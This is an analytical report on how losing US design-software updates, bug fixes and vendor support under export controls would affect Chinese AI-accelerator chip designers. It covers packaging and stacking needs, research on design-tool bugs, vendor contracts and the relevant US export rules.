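A company that stays on one node will still need new features in its design tools if it designs AI accelerators, because the chips and their packages keep growing. A standard lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimeters at once (26 by 33 millimeters). Nvidia's H100 accelerator nearly fills that area, at 814 square millimeters. Old tools can usually process a die of this size, but a full check may take days, and extra servers shorten it only as far as the software can divide the job among them.

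Accelerators are easier to design in one respect, because engineers can lay out and check one array of multipliers and then copy it across the die. Copying helps less with power analysis, because the copies share a power supply and the software has to consider the whole die at once. Synopsys now spreads this analysis across cloud servers and graphics processors.

The biggest accelerators also no longer fit on a single die. Designers put several dies in one package, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and connect them through an interposer, a thin slab filled with fine wires. Synopsys's package design tool supports TSMC interposers 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, or about 4,700 square millimeters. Each stack of HBM4, the latest generation, has 2,048 data connections, so eight stacks need more than 16,000 wires for data alone. The tools have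 to route these wires, simulate the signals and check that the contacts on each die line up with those below.

Heat and voltage also have to be worked out for the package as a whole. Suppose engineers analyze one die alone at 60 °C and find that a copper supply path loses 30 millivolts. In the package, a neighboring die heats it to 100 °C. Copper's resistance rises by roughly 0.4% per degree, so at the same current the loss becomes:

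30 × (1 + 0.004 × 40) = 34.8 millivolts

The lower voltage slows the gates. Hotter transistors also leak more current, which produces more heat and lowers the voltage further. The software must therefore repeat the heat and power calculations until the results settle. A team with separate older tools can pass files back and forth between them, but this is slow, and the resulting chip will probably have larger safety margins and run somewhat slower.

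Software can't meet some of these needs. An accelerator needs a circuit at its edge to communicate with the memory, and most companies license this circuit as a finished block, which the industry calls IP. The part of the circuit that drives the wires is a layout for one particular process.

| Need | New software | New licensed block |
|---|---|---|
| Very large die | Faster checks, power analysis of the whole die | None |
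| HBM4 memory | Interposer routing, signal simulation | Memory controller and interface |
| Several dies in a package | Joint layout, timing and checks | Link between dies, such as the UCIe standard |
| Fast links to other chips | Electromagnetic analysis | 224-gigabit link |
| Heat and voltage across dies | Joint heat and power analysis | None |

Synopsys reported working silicon for HBM4, UCIe and 224-gigabit blocks on TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm processes in April 2026. Cadence has versions for N3P, according to CIMdata. Both vendors also sell design software, but losing access to the blocks has different consequences from losing access to the software. A pirated copy of a newer software release would give a company the features it was missing, but a pirated block for TSMC's N3P would be of little use at SMIC, where engineers would have to redo the layout and prove it on test chips. An existing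 block will keep working on its own process, but it can become obsolete when memory makers move on. For example, an interface for HBM3, which has 1,024 data connections, can't make full use of HBM4.

### Why SMIC needs different features

SMIC can't buy EUV machines. The industry consensus is that mass production at 5 nm and beyond requires them, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in October that China still relies on the older machines (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026). SMIC's most advanced known process, N+3, is 7 nm-class or roughly 6 nm-class and doesn't use EUV, according to techsoda's newsletter article *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, which cites teardowns of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone chip.

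SMIC's customers therefore need more of the multi-patterning features that TSMC's customers could partly stop using at 5 nm. To get below the 80 nm limit, a foundry can print temporary lines, coat their sides and then remove the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which halves the spacing to 40 nm. Repeating the process gives 20 nm. A single EUV exposure can print the tightest wires in a 5 nm-class process, which are about 30 nm apart, but the older machines need both rounds.

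This method produces long parallel lines, which the foundry then cuts with further masks. The router must keep wires straight and on fixed tracks, and end them where a cut can be printed. Leftover metal beyond the cuts adds capacitance, which the extraction tool has to include.

None of this is new to the vendors. TSMC's first 7 nm process went into volume production in 2018 without EUV, and Intel used two rounds of line splitting for wires in its 10 nm process. Tools from 2019, such as those HiSilicon reportedly stocked up on, should therefore contain most of what SMIC needs for a 7 nm-class process. SMIC might need unusual new checks if it pushes the method further, and it needs good mask preparation software of its own, because every added mask needs correction for optical distortion. But as long as SMIC stays with FinFETs and frontside power delivery, its customers don't need gate-all-around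 models or backside power tools, so many of the features that US vendors have added for TSMC's newest nodes would be of no use to them.

### What Huawei's Tau proposal asks for

Stacking is another matter, because the old tools were written for flat chips. In May 2026, Huawei's semiconductor chief proposed a new way to measure progress in chips, by delay rather than transistor size. In He Tingbo (2026), *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, the delay has the symbol τ (tau) and should shrink by a factor α with each generation:

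next τ = current τ ÷ α

The paper puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems. Since α differs for each use, the formula works better as a target than as a prediction. The main consequence for design tools is LogicFolding, which splits circuits across two or more stacked layers of transistors.

Take the multiplier path from the extraction example, where the wires account for 200 of the 465 picoseconds. Huawei says folding shortened the wires in one processor core by about 30%. If wire delay fell in proportion, the path would gain 60 picoseconds. Each crossing between the layers costs some time, so suppose that the path crosses four times at 5 picoseconds each:

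net gain = 60 − (4 × 5) = 40 picoseconds

Folding helps only when the saving is greater than the penalty from the crossings, and the design tool has to work this out for a huge number of paths.

Designers of ordinary stacked chips assign whole blocks, such as a cache, to one die or the other. They agree on the connection points and then design each die more or less separately. Full LogicFolding would split the blocks and assign individual gates. According to He Tingbo, the software must then place cells throughout the stack as a single design and check the timing of paths that run through both layers. Because the layers come from different wafers, one may be slow and the other fast. If each wafer can be slow, typical or fast, two layers give 9 combinations and three layers give 27, not counting differences in voltage or temperature.

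Huawei has preliminary internal tools for this, and He Tingbo calls a full toolchain "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade". Chinese suppliers and universities have begun to respond. Tom's Hardware reported that Peking University's prototype shortened the wires in open-source test circuits by 30%. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reported that Huawei has tried a chain of linked Chinese tools on a real chip project. In *The Chip Insider*, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart for analysis, still counted the quality of the Chinese tools among the main unknowns.

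The first commercial chip with LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, probably needed much less than the full toolchain. Huawei claims 55% more transistors per square millimeter on the same process (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). According to techsoda, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis objects that Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. A teardown showed that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Other companies already stack such blocks with existing tools. He Tingbo's paper describes the first version as conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths.

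Heat is another reason for caution. Huawei says its folded phone chip runs cooler than its flat predecessor because folding shortens the wires, which use more power than the transistors they connect (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*). But a phone chip uses a few watts and a large accelerator uses hundreds, so this result doesn't show whether folded accelerators will stay cool enough.

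Accelerators have a strong reason to move to stacking. Doubling the sides of a square die quadruples its computing area but only doubles its edge, where memory connections and power come in on today's packages. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend accelerators until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then it will combine separate dies with more established packaging methods, which need the joint layout, heat and power analysis that TSMC's customers also use. US vendors already sell those features, so Huawei has the most to gain from updates to them in the next few years. Updates might help less with full folding, since Synopsys's announcements with TSMC describe tools for assembling several dies, not for splitting a block between them gate by gate.

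## Bug fixes and what their absence costs

Updates also fix bugs in features that customers already use. A company cut off from updates loses these fixes even if it stays on one node and needs no new features. Its loss depends on how often bugs stop its work and how quickly its engineers can work around them without the vendor.

### From a failing test to a new release

Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, reported a bug in Vivado, AMD's design software for FPGAs (chips that customers can rewire after manufacture). Vivado's placement and routing program had replaced a constant 1 with a 0 at one input of a small circuit. The program finished normally, but the circuit no longer did the same thing as the original.

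The researchers first saw the bug in a larger random circuit. A program then removed parts of that circuit until removing anything more made the bug disappear, which gave AMD a short test case. AMD confirmed the bug, filed a change request and suggested marking the affected cells so that Vivado wouldn't optimize them. The bug was in version 2024.2, and AMD fixed it two releases later, in 2025.2. Until then, a customer with a deadline would have depended on the workaround.

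Cadence's *Known Problems and Solutions Process* describes a similar procedure, in which the company turns customers' change requests into lists of open problems, with any workaround and the release that should contain the fix. One such list, *Known Problems and Solutions in Virtuoso Studio IC23.1*, covers only the problems known at release, and customers have to log in to the support website for the current list. After the restrictions of May 2025, Chinese customers had only limited access to support portals, as Randall wrote that year in TechNode. They therefore risked losing the workarounds as well as the fixes. US export rules have an exception for some bug fixes, but a customer who can't report a bug depends on someone else to report it.

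Vendors ship many fixes in small releases between major versions. Cadence's *Virtuoso Studio IC25.1 ISR6 Now Available* (2026) announced the sixth service release for that version on June 9. If the version came out in 2025, as its number suggests, Cadence has issued a service release at least every three months on average. A major release then includes earlier patches. For example, Intel's release notes for the Quartus design software, which include *Software Issues Resolved*, list the patches included in version 25.1.

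Outsiders can't easily count the fixes. Cadence's *Sigrity and Systems Analysis 2025.1 HF2 Release Now Available* (2026) refers customers to a file inside the installation for the list. The chipmaker Microchip publishes more. Its *Resolved Issues* describes fixes to Synplify, a Synopsys synthesis tool, including one for a bug that wrote a memory's starting contents in binary but labeled them as hexadecimal. The Synplify versions for Microchip's 2024.1 and 2024.2 software both had this bug, so a customer who upgraded from one to the other would still have needed a workaround.

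### Crashes, poor results and silent errors

Crashes are the easiest bugs to deal with, because engineers notice them at once and can often tell from the log which part of the program failed. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) describes a crash in Vivado caused by a long chain of nested conditions that mixed signed and unsigned numbers. An engineer could probably avoid the crash by splitting the expression into several simpler ones, but finding that expression in a design with millions of gates would take longer.

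Some bugs only make the results worse. A router may leave thousands of wires that break layout rules, or a synthesis tool may use more gates than it should. Engineers must then work out whether the tool has a bug or the design is difficult. They can place some cells by hand or split a block in two, but the chip may still end up larger or slower.

Silent errors are the most dangerous, because the tool reports success. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes one in Yosys, a free synthesis tool that can also prepare designs for formal checking. When engineers used a particular command to attach tests to a design, version 0.61 discarded the tests. The checker then had nothing to test and passed a design with a known fault. When the researchers wrote the same tests directly into the design, the check failed, as it should have. This workaround is easy, but engineers will only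 look for it if they suspect a problem.

It also helps to compare tools that different people wrote. Kubavat (2026), in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++*, built a program that converts hardware descriptions into C++ models. One test circuit added two 8-bit numbers and halved the sum. With both inputs at 255, the circuit and the model should have worked as follows:

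8-bit circuit: 255 + 255 = 510, which becomes 254 in 8 bits; half of 254 is 127

C++ model: 255 + 255 = 510; half of 510 is 255

Kubavat's first checking program applied the hardware language's rules to the C++ code, so it passed the faulty model. Kubavat found the error only by running the model and comparing it with Verilator, an independent simulator.

A chip design normally passes through several checks, so a fault in one tool doesn't necessarily lead to a faulty chip. An equivalence checker can catch a synthesis error, for instance. But Cosgrove and colleagues point out that placement and routing come after most of the checking. Teams designing custom chips usually run the equivalence checker again at that stage, which would probably catch an error like Vivado's. But equivalence checkers have bugs too, and engineers have described at least one error of this kind that they found only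 in the finished chip. Errors in extraction, like the missing wire correction in the earlier timing example, are even harder to catch.

The table gives the main ways around each type of bug. The entries are judgments based on how the tools work.

| Type of bug | Change the design or write a script | Go back to an older version | Use another vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Usually works once engineers find the cause | Works if the older version lacks the bug | Often works for simulation and synthesis |
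| Poor results | Helps, after trial and error | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps, but takes weeks to set up |
| Silent error | Usually easy once engineers know about it | Can expose the error by comparison | Best way to expose the error |

A team that finds a bug in a frozen installation can go back to an older version it has kept, but it can't try a newer one. It can also use a second vendor's tool, even if both vendors have stopped sending updates, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. Bugs are hardest to work around at signoff. A team that finds one in Calibre can compare its results with another checker's, but it still needs a clean result from Calibre if the foundry requires one.

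### What random tests find

Researchers look for these bugs by generating test circuits and checking what the tools do with them. Cosgrove and colleagues used a program called Fuznet to feed 57,316 random circuits to Vivado. The tool crashed on 288 of them and, in another 1,904 cases (3.3%), produced a circuit that wasn't equivalent to the original. The researchers isolated only two bugs from these failures, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how many bugs a tool has.

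*A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Vermei, a program that adds or removes code in parts of a design that don't affect its output. If the synthesized circuit then behaves differently, the synthesis tool has made a mistake. The researchers ran Vermei for five months on Yosys, Vivado and Quartus. A similar program, Lin-Hunter, described in *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound*, learns which changes to a design are most likely to expose new bugs.

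| Program | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers | Fixed or due for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuznet | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vermei | 15 | 13, of which 4 were already known | At least 1 |
| Lin-Hunter | 18 | 18 | 8 or 15 (the paper gives both numbers) |

The programs found different types of bug partly because they searched for different things. Zhang and colleagues classed 11 of their 15 bugs as wrong output, three as crashes and one as a hang. Seventeen of Lin-Hunter's 18 bugs were in Vivado, and most were crashes, because its method relied on crash logs. Progress has been quick. Verismith, an older program of this kind, found 11 bugs in two years, while Lin-Hunter found 18 in three months.

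Simulators have bugs as well. In *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026) had a language model write designs with rarely used SystemVerilog features. They ran each design on several simulators and compared the signals at every clock tick. They found 15 previously unreported bugs and inconsistencies across Verilator, Icarus Verilog and the commercial simulator ModelSim. Kubavat found two more bugs in Verilator while testing 2,184 modules from open-source projects. One of these bugs caused a write to a nonexistent bit to change an existing bit.

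These numbers don't show how often a bug stops a commercial project. Random circuits can be very different from the ones engineers design, and much of this research covers free software or FPGA tools. Vendors know more about their own products but don't have to publish what they know. *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools* (2025) reports that Cadence has used a test generator called ChiGen on its Jasper formal checker, but the results are confidential.

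Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new versions of the same tools, which is more useful for judging a frozen installation. They ran Vermei ten times on each version, for up to 72 hours per run. It found an average of 4.8 bugs in Yosys 0.15 and 3.2 in Yosys 0.40. For Vivado, the average fell from 3.6 in version 2020.1 to 2.4 in version 2023.2. In both cases, the older version had about 50% more of the bugs that Vermei could find. A customer cut off from updates would therefore be at a real disadvantage, but it would build up slowly, since the two Vivado versions are more than three years apart.

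### How often chips need a respin

A silent error that gets through signoff can force a respin, in which the chip is manufactured again with new masks. Respins have become the norm. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster reported that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had succeeded with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) counts 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on custom chips. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

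Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. Foster also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, but not bugs in the design tools, so the survey gives no figure for respins caused by tools. Some of these may be counted under other categories, because a team whose extraction tool miscalculated a wire's resistance would probably report a timing problem. Siemens also sells design tools, so it has little reason to draw attention to their faults.

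Still, most of the known causes lie outside the design tools. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, citing the Siemens survey, attributed 70% of respins to design errors that followed changes in the specification. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), no single figure explains the recent decline, but a growing part of the risk comes from interactions between hardware and software, which can make a product fail even if each block is correct. Better updates to a router or rule checker wouldn't prevent either problem.

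A team with a frozen installation also keeps many of the tools that help prevent respins, including its formal checker. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that in the 2024 survey, projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins. Those projects may also have had better engineers or bigger budgets.

### Estimating the delay

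The expected delay from losing bug fixes has two parts:

expected delay = B × (A − V) + p × R

B is the number of blocking bugs in a project (those that hold up the whole schedule). A is the average time the team needs to find a workaround alone, and V is the time until the vendor supplies a fix or workaround. R is the delay a respin causes, and p is the added chance of one. If the team can solve a problem faster than the vendor, it will do so even with support, so A − V should never count as less than zero.

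No public data gives these values for AI accelerators. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed input | Familiar design and process | Middle case | New features or packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking bugs (B) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Weeks to a workaround alone (A) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weeks to a vendor's fix or workaround (V) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added chance of a respin (p) | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
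| Weeks lost to a respin (R) | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| **Expected delay in weeks** | **1.1** | **8.5** | **33.3** |

In the middle case, the calculation is:

4 × (3 − 1) + 0.02 × 26 = 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 weeks

That is a delay of about 8% for a two-year project. If we also assume that a respin costs $30 million, the added risk has an expected cost of $600,000, though an actual project would either avoid this respin or pay the full $30 million.

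Almost all of the delay comes from finding workarounds. For respins to add another eight weeks, the frozen tools would have to raise the chance of a respin by about 31 percentage points, which is implausible if tools cause few respins. Even the half week in the example may be too high, because nearly all projects in the 2026 survey needed a respin anyway, and a team could often correct an error caused by a tool in the same round as its other mistakes.

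The result depends most on how many blocking bugs there are and how long they take to solve. A vendor's application engineer may recognize a bug from another customer's project, while a team working alone has to start from the beginning. AI agents that can diagnose tool bugs and write workarounds could considerably shorten the time a team needs on its own. V is also short in the example because it includes workarounds. If the team had to wait for the next major release, it would often do better to solve the bug itself, and losing the vendor would matter less.

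### Why some teams prefer an old version

Many design teams avoid upgrading their tools in the middle of a project, even when they can get every update. Cosgrove and colleagues note that small changes in the input can alter the output of some placement and routing programs, and a new version of the program can do the same. Engineers may then have to fix timing problems in blocks they had already finished. A new version can also bring new bugs. In week-long tests by Zhang and colleagues, Vermei found a previously unknown bug in the newer version of each of the three tools tested.

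A frozen version becomes more predictable with use. Suppose two of the four blocking bugs in the middle case come up again in the team's next project. The engineers already know how to avoid them, so the time lost to workarounds falls from eight weeks to four. Bugs are most likely to recur like this at a company that makes similar chips on the same SMIC process.

A team that freezes its tools by choice can still ask for a patch if it hits a bug it can't work around, and it can upgrade once the project is finished. The patch may require an upgrade anyway, because developers mainly fix bugs in the latest releases, as Zhang and colleagues observe. An engineer on Altera_Forum, a chipmaker's user forum, similarly warned about 12 years ago that the vendor would want customers to install the latest version before it looked into a bug. Customers who stay on an old version therefore go without some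 fixes, but they can get them when a project depends on it.

Export controls cut off bug fixes from the vendor, which accelerator designers may need more than most customers do. When these designers move to larger packages or stacked dies, they start using parts of the software that few customers had tried when their installation stopped receiving updates. They can't rely on old workarounds for bugs in these features, and going back to an earlier version won't help if it lacks the feature.

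## Application engineers and what customers pay for

When a design tool fails in the middle of a project, the customer usually turns to one of the vendor's application engineers, whose job is mostly to make the software work on customers' projects rather than to write it. Customers normally pay for this help and for updates in the same contract.

### Before and during a project

Cadence counts application engineers as part of its sales force in its annual report to US regulators, *CDNS FY 2025 Form 10 K*. A sale can take six months or more, and during that time the engineers help customers try out the tools on site.

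After the sale, application engineers help set up the customer's design flow, the scripts that run each tool in turn and pass its results to the next. They also tune the flow for the foundry's process. The process design kit sets limits for the layout but leaves many choices open, such as which metal layers to use for long wires and how tightly to pack the cells. If the cells are packed slightly too tightly, the router may leave thousands of errors that it can't fix. In the job advertisement *Senior Applications Engineer-EDA*, Synopsys looks for engineers whom colleagues consult on hard problems at 7 nm and below. Siemens wants its Calibre engineers to support customers' tape-outs, speed up design checks and visit customers when problems arise.

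When a tool fails, the application engineer tries to reproduce the failure on the vendor's own computers. Synopsys lists this task in *Analog/Mixed-Signal Applications Engineer*. If the failure recurs there, the customer's servers are probably not the cause, and the vendor's developers can study it. In the meantime, the engineer looks for a workaround. Siemens EDA also expects its support engineers to pass on customers' requests for new features. Customers who lose this contact have less influence over what the vendor builds next. That could matter to SMIC's customers, because they need multi-patterning features that TSMC's customers now use less.

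Job advertisements show what vendors want from these engineers, but not how much they achieve. An application engineer writing on Cadence Community claimed that they had been involved in every tape-out by Cadence's customers, which is probably an exaggeration. A colleague explained more convincingly that application engineers are valuable because they work on many kinds of designs at different nodes. A customer's own team may finish only one large chip every year or two.

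### A chip that won't start

In *Application Engineering, Sr Engineer*, Synopsys describes a typical problem. A customer's chip fails to start on an emulator, and the application engineer has to trace the fault through the hardware code and the C code without ready-made instructions.

Suppose the chip is an AI accelerator whose control processor starts normally in simulation but does nothing on the emulator. In simulation, the testbench begins loading the startup program into memory, waits 100 nanoseconds for the loading to finish, and then switches the processor on. Real circuits have no direct equivalent of this "wait" command, so the program that prepares the design for the emulator ignores it. The processor therefore starts before the startup program has loaded, finds no instructions and stops.

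The manual may well explain that the emulator ignores such delays, but an engineer looking at a dead processor has no particular reason to read about them, and the relevant warning may be one line among thousands in a log. An application engineer who has seen the same fault at other companies would check the startup timing first.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the fault has six possible causes and each takes two days to check. If all six seem equally likely, the team will check 3.5 of them on average before finding the right one:

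3.5 × 2 = 7 days

Now suppose an application engineer knows from experience that the ignored delay is the cause 70% of the time, and that each of the others accounts for 6%. Checking the delay first shortens the average search:

(0.70 × 1 + 0.06 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)) × 2 = 3.8 days

The numbers are invented, but much of an application engineer's value probably comes from knowing where to look first. The customer needs this advice only once, because its own engineers will recognize the problem next time. Vendor support is therefore most valuable to a team that is new to a tool, a node or a type of package.

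### What the contracts include

Cadence mostly sells two- to three-year licenses that include updates. Some also let customers swap products and use new ones released during the term. It sells a small portion of its software under perpetual licenses, which don't include the right to use new technology.

Synopsys's licenses for chip design software generally run for two to three years and include updates, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for the year to October 2025. The company provides support through its application engineers and a customer website with technical documents and answers to common questions. Customers can pay extra for help from its consultants.

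US accounting rules require both companies to decide whether the license, the updates and the support are separate promises to the customer, and both treat them as one. Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract for $30 million. If the vendor treats everything as one promise, it counts $10 million as revenue each year, even though the customer received working software on the first day. If the license is a separate promise worth $20 million, the vendor counts that amount at the start and spreads the other $10 million over the three years.

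Cadence recognized 76% of its 2025 revenue over time, down from 81% in 2023. That figure also includes services, royalties and hardware leases, so it doesn't measure the share from software with updates alone. Cadence says the mix depends mainly on how much hardware and how many licensed circuit blocks it delivers in a given year, so the decline doesn't mean that updates have become less important.

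Synopsys calls updates "integral to maintaining the utility of the software licenses" in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to July 2026. It spent $2.48 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, or 35% of revenue, according to the filings database edgar.tools. That is about 13 times the total revenue of Empyrean, China's largest supplier of design tools. Synopsys spent between 34% and 36% of its revenue on research and development in each of the five years from 2021, for a total of $9.5 billion. Not all of this paid for updates to chip design software, because Synopsys also develops licensed circuit blocks and, since July 2025, Ansys's simulation products.

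The cost of support is harder to isolate. In the nine months to July 2026, Synopsys spent $2.13 billion on research and development and $452 million on providing maintenance and services, including telephone and on-site support. The second figure also covers consulting and excludes some support costs that the company records elsewhere. Synopsys had about 28,000 employees at the end of its 2025 financial year, about three quarters of them engineers, and Cadence had about 13,800 at the end of 2025, but these figures don't separate application engineers from developers.

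### How much the accounting proves

The accounting rules determine when the vendor counts its revenue, not how useful the software is to the customer, so these accounts don't prove that design software is nearly worthless without updates. In the $30 million example, a customer that loses its updates after one year can still run the programs, so it has not lost two thirds of the software's value.

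Synopsys's accounts do allow a more useful comparison, because the company doesn't treat all its products the same way:

| Synopsys product | Does it treat updates or maintenance as a separate promise? | When it counts the sale as revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | No | Over the license term |
| Ansys software for analyzing chips | No | Over the license term |
| Ansys software for simulating structures and fluids | Yes | When the license starts |
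| Emulators | Yes | On shipment |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Yes | When the license starts |

Synopsys does not consider updates integral to keeping Ansys's general engineering software useful. One likely reason is that the physics of a bending beam stays the same, while chip manufacturing keeps changing. Synopsys treats Ansys's chip analysis tools, which need to keep up with new nodes, the same way as its own design software, so the distinction seems to depend on what the software is for, not on which company wrote it. This is reasonable evidence that updates matter more in chip design than in most other engineering work.

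The table doesn't show how quickly software loses its usefulness, though. Updates could be "integral" to a tool whether it becomes useless within a year or falls behind over ten. Synopsys applies the same rule to logic simulators, which hardly depend on the foundry, and to extraction tools, which need new data for every process. Its judgment also covers customers in general, including those that stay on one process for years.

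Vendors also have a commercial reason to sell everything together. When perpetual licenses were common, many customers stopped paying and kept using an old version. Customers with time-based licenses can't lawfully do that. Synopsys says its time-based model makes its business more stable. The accounts describe contracts that the vendors largely designed, so they can't show how much customers would pay for updates alone. Some of Cadence's customers still buy perpetual licenses without new technology, which suggests that fixed software is worth something to them. Cadence also treats the license and updates as separate for certain software.

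A direct measurement would compare teams that lost their updates with similar teams that kept them, looking at how many chips each team finished, how late the chips were and which nodes they used.

### Who can manage without the vendor's engineers

Large chip companies often have their own tool teams, which write scripts, test new releases and help designers when something breaks. Some also write their own design tools, such as Huawei's internal tools for LogicFolding, and both Synopsys and Cadence list in-house tools among their competition. Synopsys also lets customers connect their own programs to its main set of digital design tools.

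An in-house team can do much of an application engineer's work, including setting up flows and finding workarounds. But it can't change the vendor's source code or ask the developers why the router behaves as it does, and it sees only its own company's projects. A start-up designing its first accelerator may have no tool team, so losing support would probably hurt it more than it would hurt Huawei, which the United States targeted first.

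Chinese companies can also hire the vendors' former employees. Cadence names Empyrean, Xpeedic, X-EPIC, Primarius, Univista and Giga Design Automation as Chinese competitors. It also says that companies in its industry that lose employees to competitors often accuse those competitors of unfair hiring. This suggests that such moves are common, although Cadence is describing the whole industry and not China specifically.

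The vendors don't publish figures for support engineers who leave to join Chinese companies. Synopsys reported that 5.7% of its employees worldwide left voluntarily in its 2025 financial year. If the same rate applied to a group of 1,000 engineers in China, the number leaving within five years would be:

1,000 × (1 − 0.943⁵) = 254

Only some of the US vendors' support engineers in China would join local tool companies or chip designers, but a long ban could speed up these moves. If the vendors had little support work left there, they would probably dismiss many of these engineers, and Chinese companies could hire a large number of experienced people at once.

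These engineers would be especially useful to a company with a frozen installation. A former employee's knowledge of a tool normally goes out of date as the vendor releases new versions. A frozen tool doesn't change, so someone who left the vendor in 2025 could still help with a 2025 release in 2030. They could no longer consult the developers, though, and their experience would be less useful for later nodes or packages. They also couldn't lawfully take the vendor's source code or other trade secrets with them.

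AI agents may be able to take over some of this troubleshooting. But ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI agents for chip design, has a job advertisement titled *Applications Engineer* for human engineers who train customers, plan how to introduce the product and report bugs to its developers. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it suggests that customers still want human help when they adopt new tools.

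Customers keep what application engineers taught them before a ban. Synopsys asks its engineers to write guides that let users solve common problems without contacting support, and it runs courses on its tools and design methods. If the vendor closes its support website, customers still have the guides and scripts they downloaded.

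## How US export rules reach updates and support

Every update that a US software vendor sends to a customer in China is a new export. The main US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, apply when someone sends an item abroad or later passes it on. The vendor must therefore follow the rules in force on the day it sends a patch, even if it delivered the original program without restriction years before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the regulations, can require an export license for the patch. This license is the government's permission to export, and is separate from the software license that the customer buys from the vendor.

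### Items, companies and uses

Whether a delivery needs an export license depends on the item, the recipient and the purpose.

BIS gives controlled items a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Most chip design software falls under 3D991. The related technology, meaning technical information such as a manual or an engineer's advice, falls under 3E991. Items under either code ordinarily don't need a license for export to China.

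Stricter rules apply if the customer is on the Entity List, which names companies that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. BIS added Huawei and dozens of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, in May 2019, and US vendors have since needed an export license to send them even ordinary design software. BIS added SMIC in December 2020, so US vendors also need a license to send it the trial versions and technical data that they normally share with a foundry while preparing tools for a new node.

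BIS can also restrict ordinary items for particular uses. Its regulation *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers any design software or related technology that the vendor knows a customer will use to design an "advanced-node" chip for manufacture in China. A logic chip is "advanced-node" if it is made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or if it uses FinFETs or gate-all-around transistors. The definition therefore includes every accelerator that SMIC makes on its 7 nm-class processes. BIS added this wording in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), but presented it as clarifying an existing restriction.

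Several of these controls can apply to the same customer, and BIS then expects the vendor to meet all of them. A vendor doesn't need an export license to send a patch for an ordinary simulator to a Chinese company that designs 28 nm chips for washing machines. But it needs a license to send the same patch to Huawei, which is on the Entity List, or to an unlisted start-up whose accelerator SMIC will make at 7 nm, because that end use is restricted.

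Under the advanced-node rule, BIS presumes it will refuse license applications for Chinese companies, but it decides case by case when a foreign product that needs no such license does the same job. Vendors may therefore get licenses most easily for tools that Chinese companies can already replace, and those tools give the United States the least leverage.

The advanced-node rule depends on what the vendor knows or has reason to know. A customer who downloads a general patch reveals little about its plans, but one who asks an application engineer why a layout fails SMIC's 7 nm rule deck reveals both the node and the factory. The rule is therefore probably better at stopping close technical help than at stopping downloads.

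In December 2024, BIS also added several warning signs that exporters must investigate before they proceed. One is a new customer whose managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company. Another is a request for a service that the vendor designed for a former customer that is now listed. A vendor that doubts whether a product reached its user lawfully must resolve that doubt before servicing or upgrading it. These warnings apply to the shell companies Randall described, but they help only if the vendor notices the connection.

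### Features with their own codes

In August 2022, BIS created a separate export control code, 3D006, for software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, if the software turns RTL code into a finished layout or optimizes power or timing. Such software had previously fallen under the ordinary category. Vendors have needed a license to export it to China since October 14, 2022.

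The export control code describes a function, so a vendor can leave that function out. If it removes gate-all-around support from the same router, that version falls back under 3D991, and the vendor can keep selling and updating it in China. Customers can't use this version for Samsung's 3 nm or TSMC's 2 nm process, but they still get improvements for older nodes. This may explain why Reinsch and Junusova found that many Chinese customers lost updates after August 2022 while China remained a large market.

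The vendor has to keep the two versions separate in every later release. Shipping one program with the restricted feature locked by a key would be simpler, but then the vendor would be exporting the restricted code, and somebody might break the lock.

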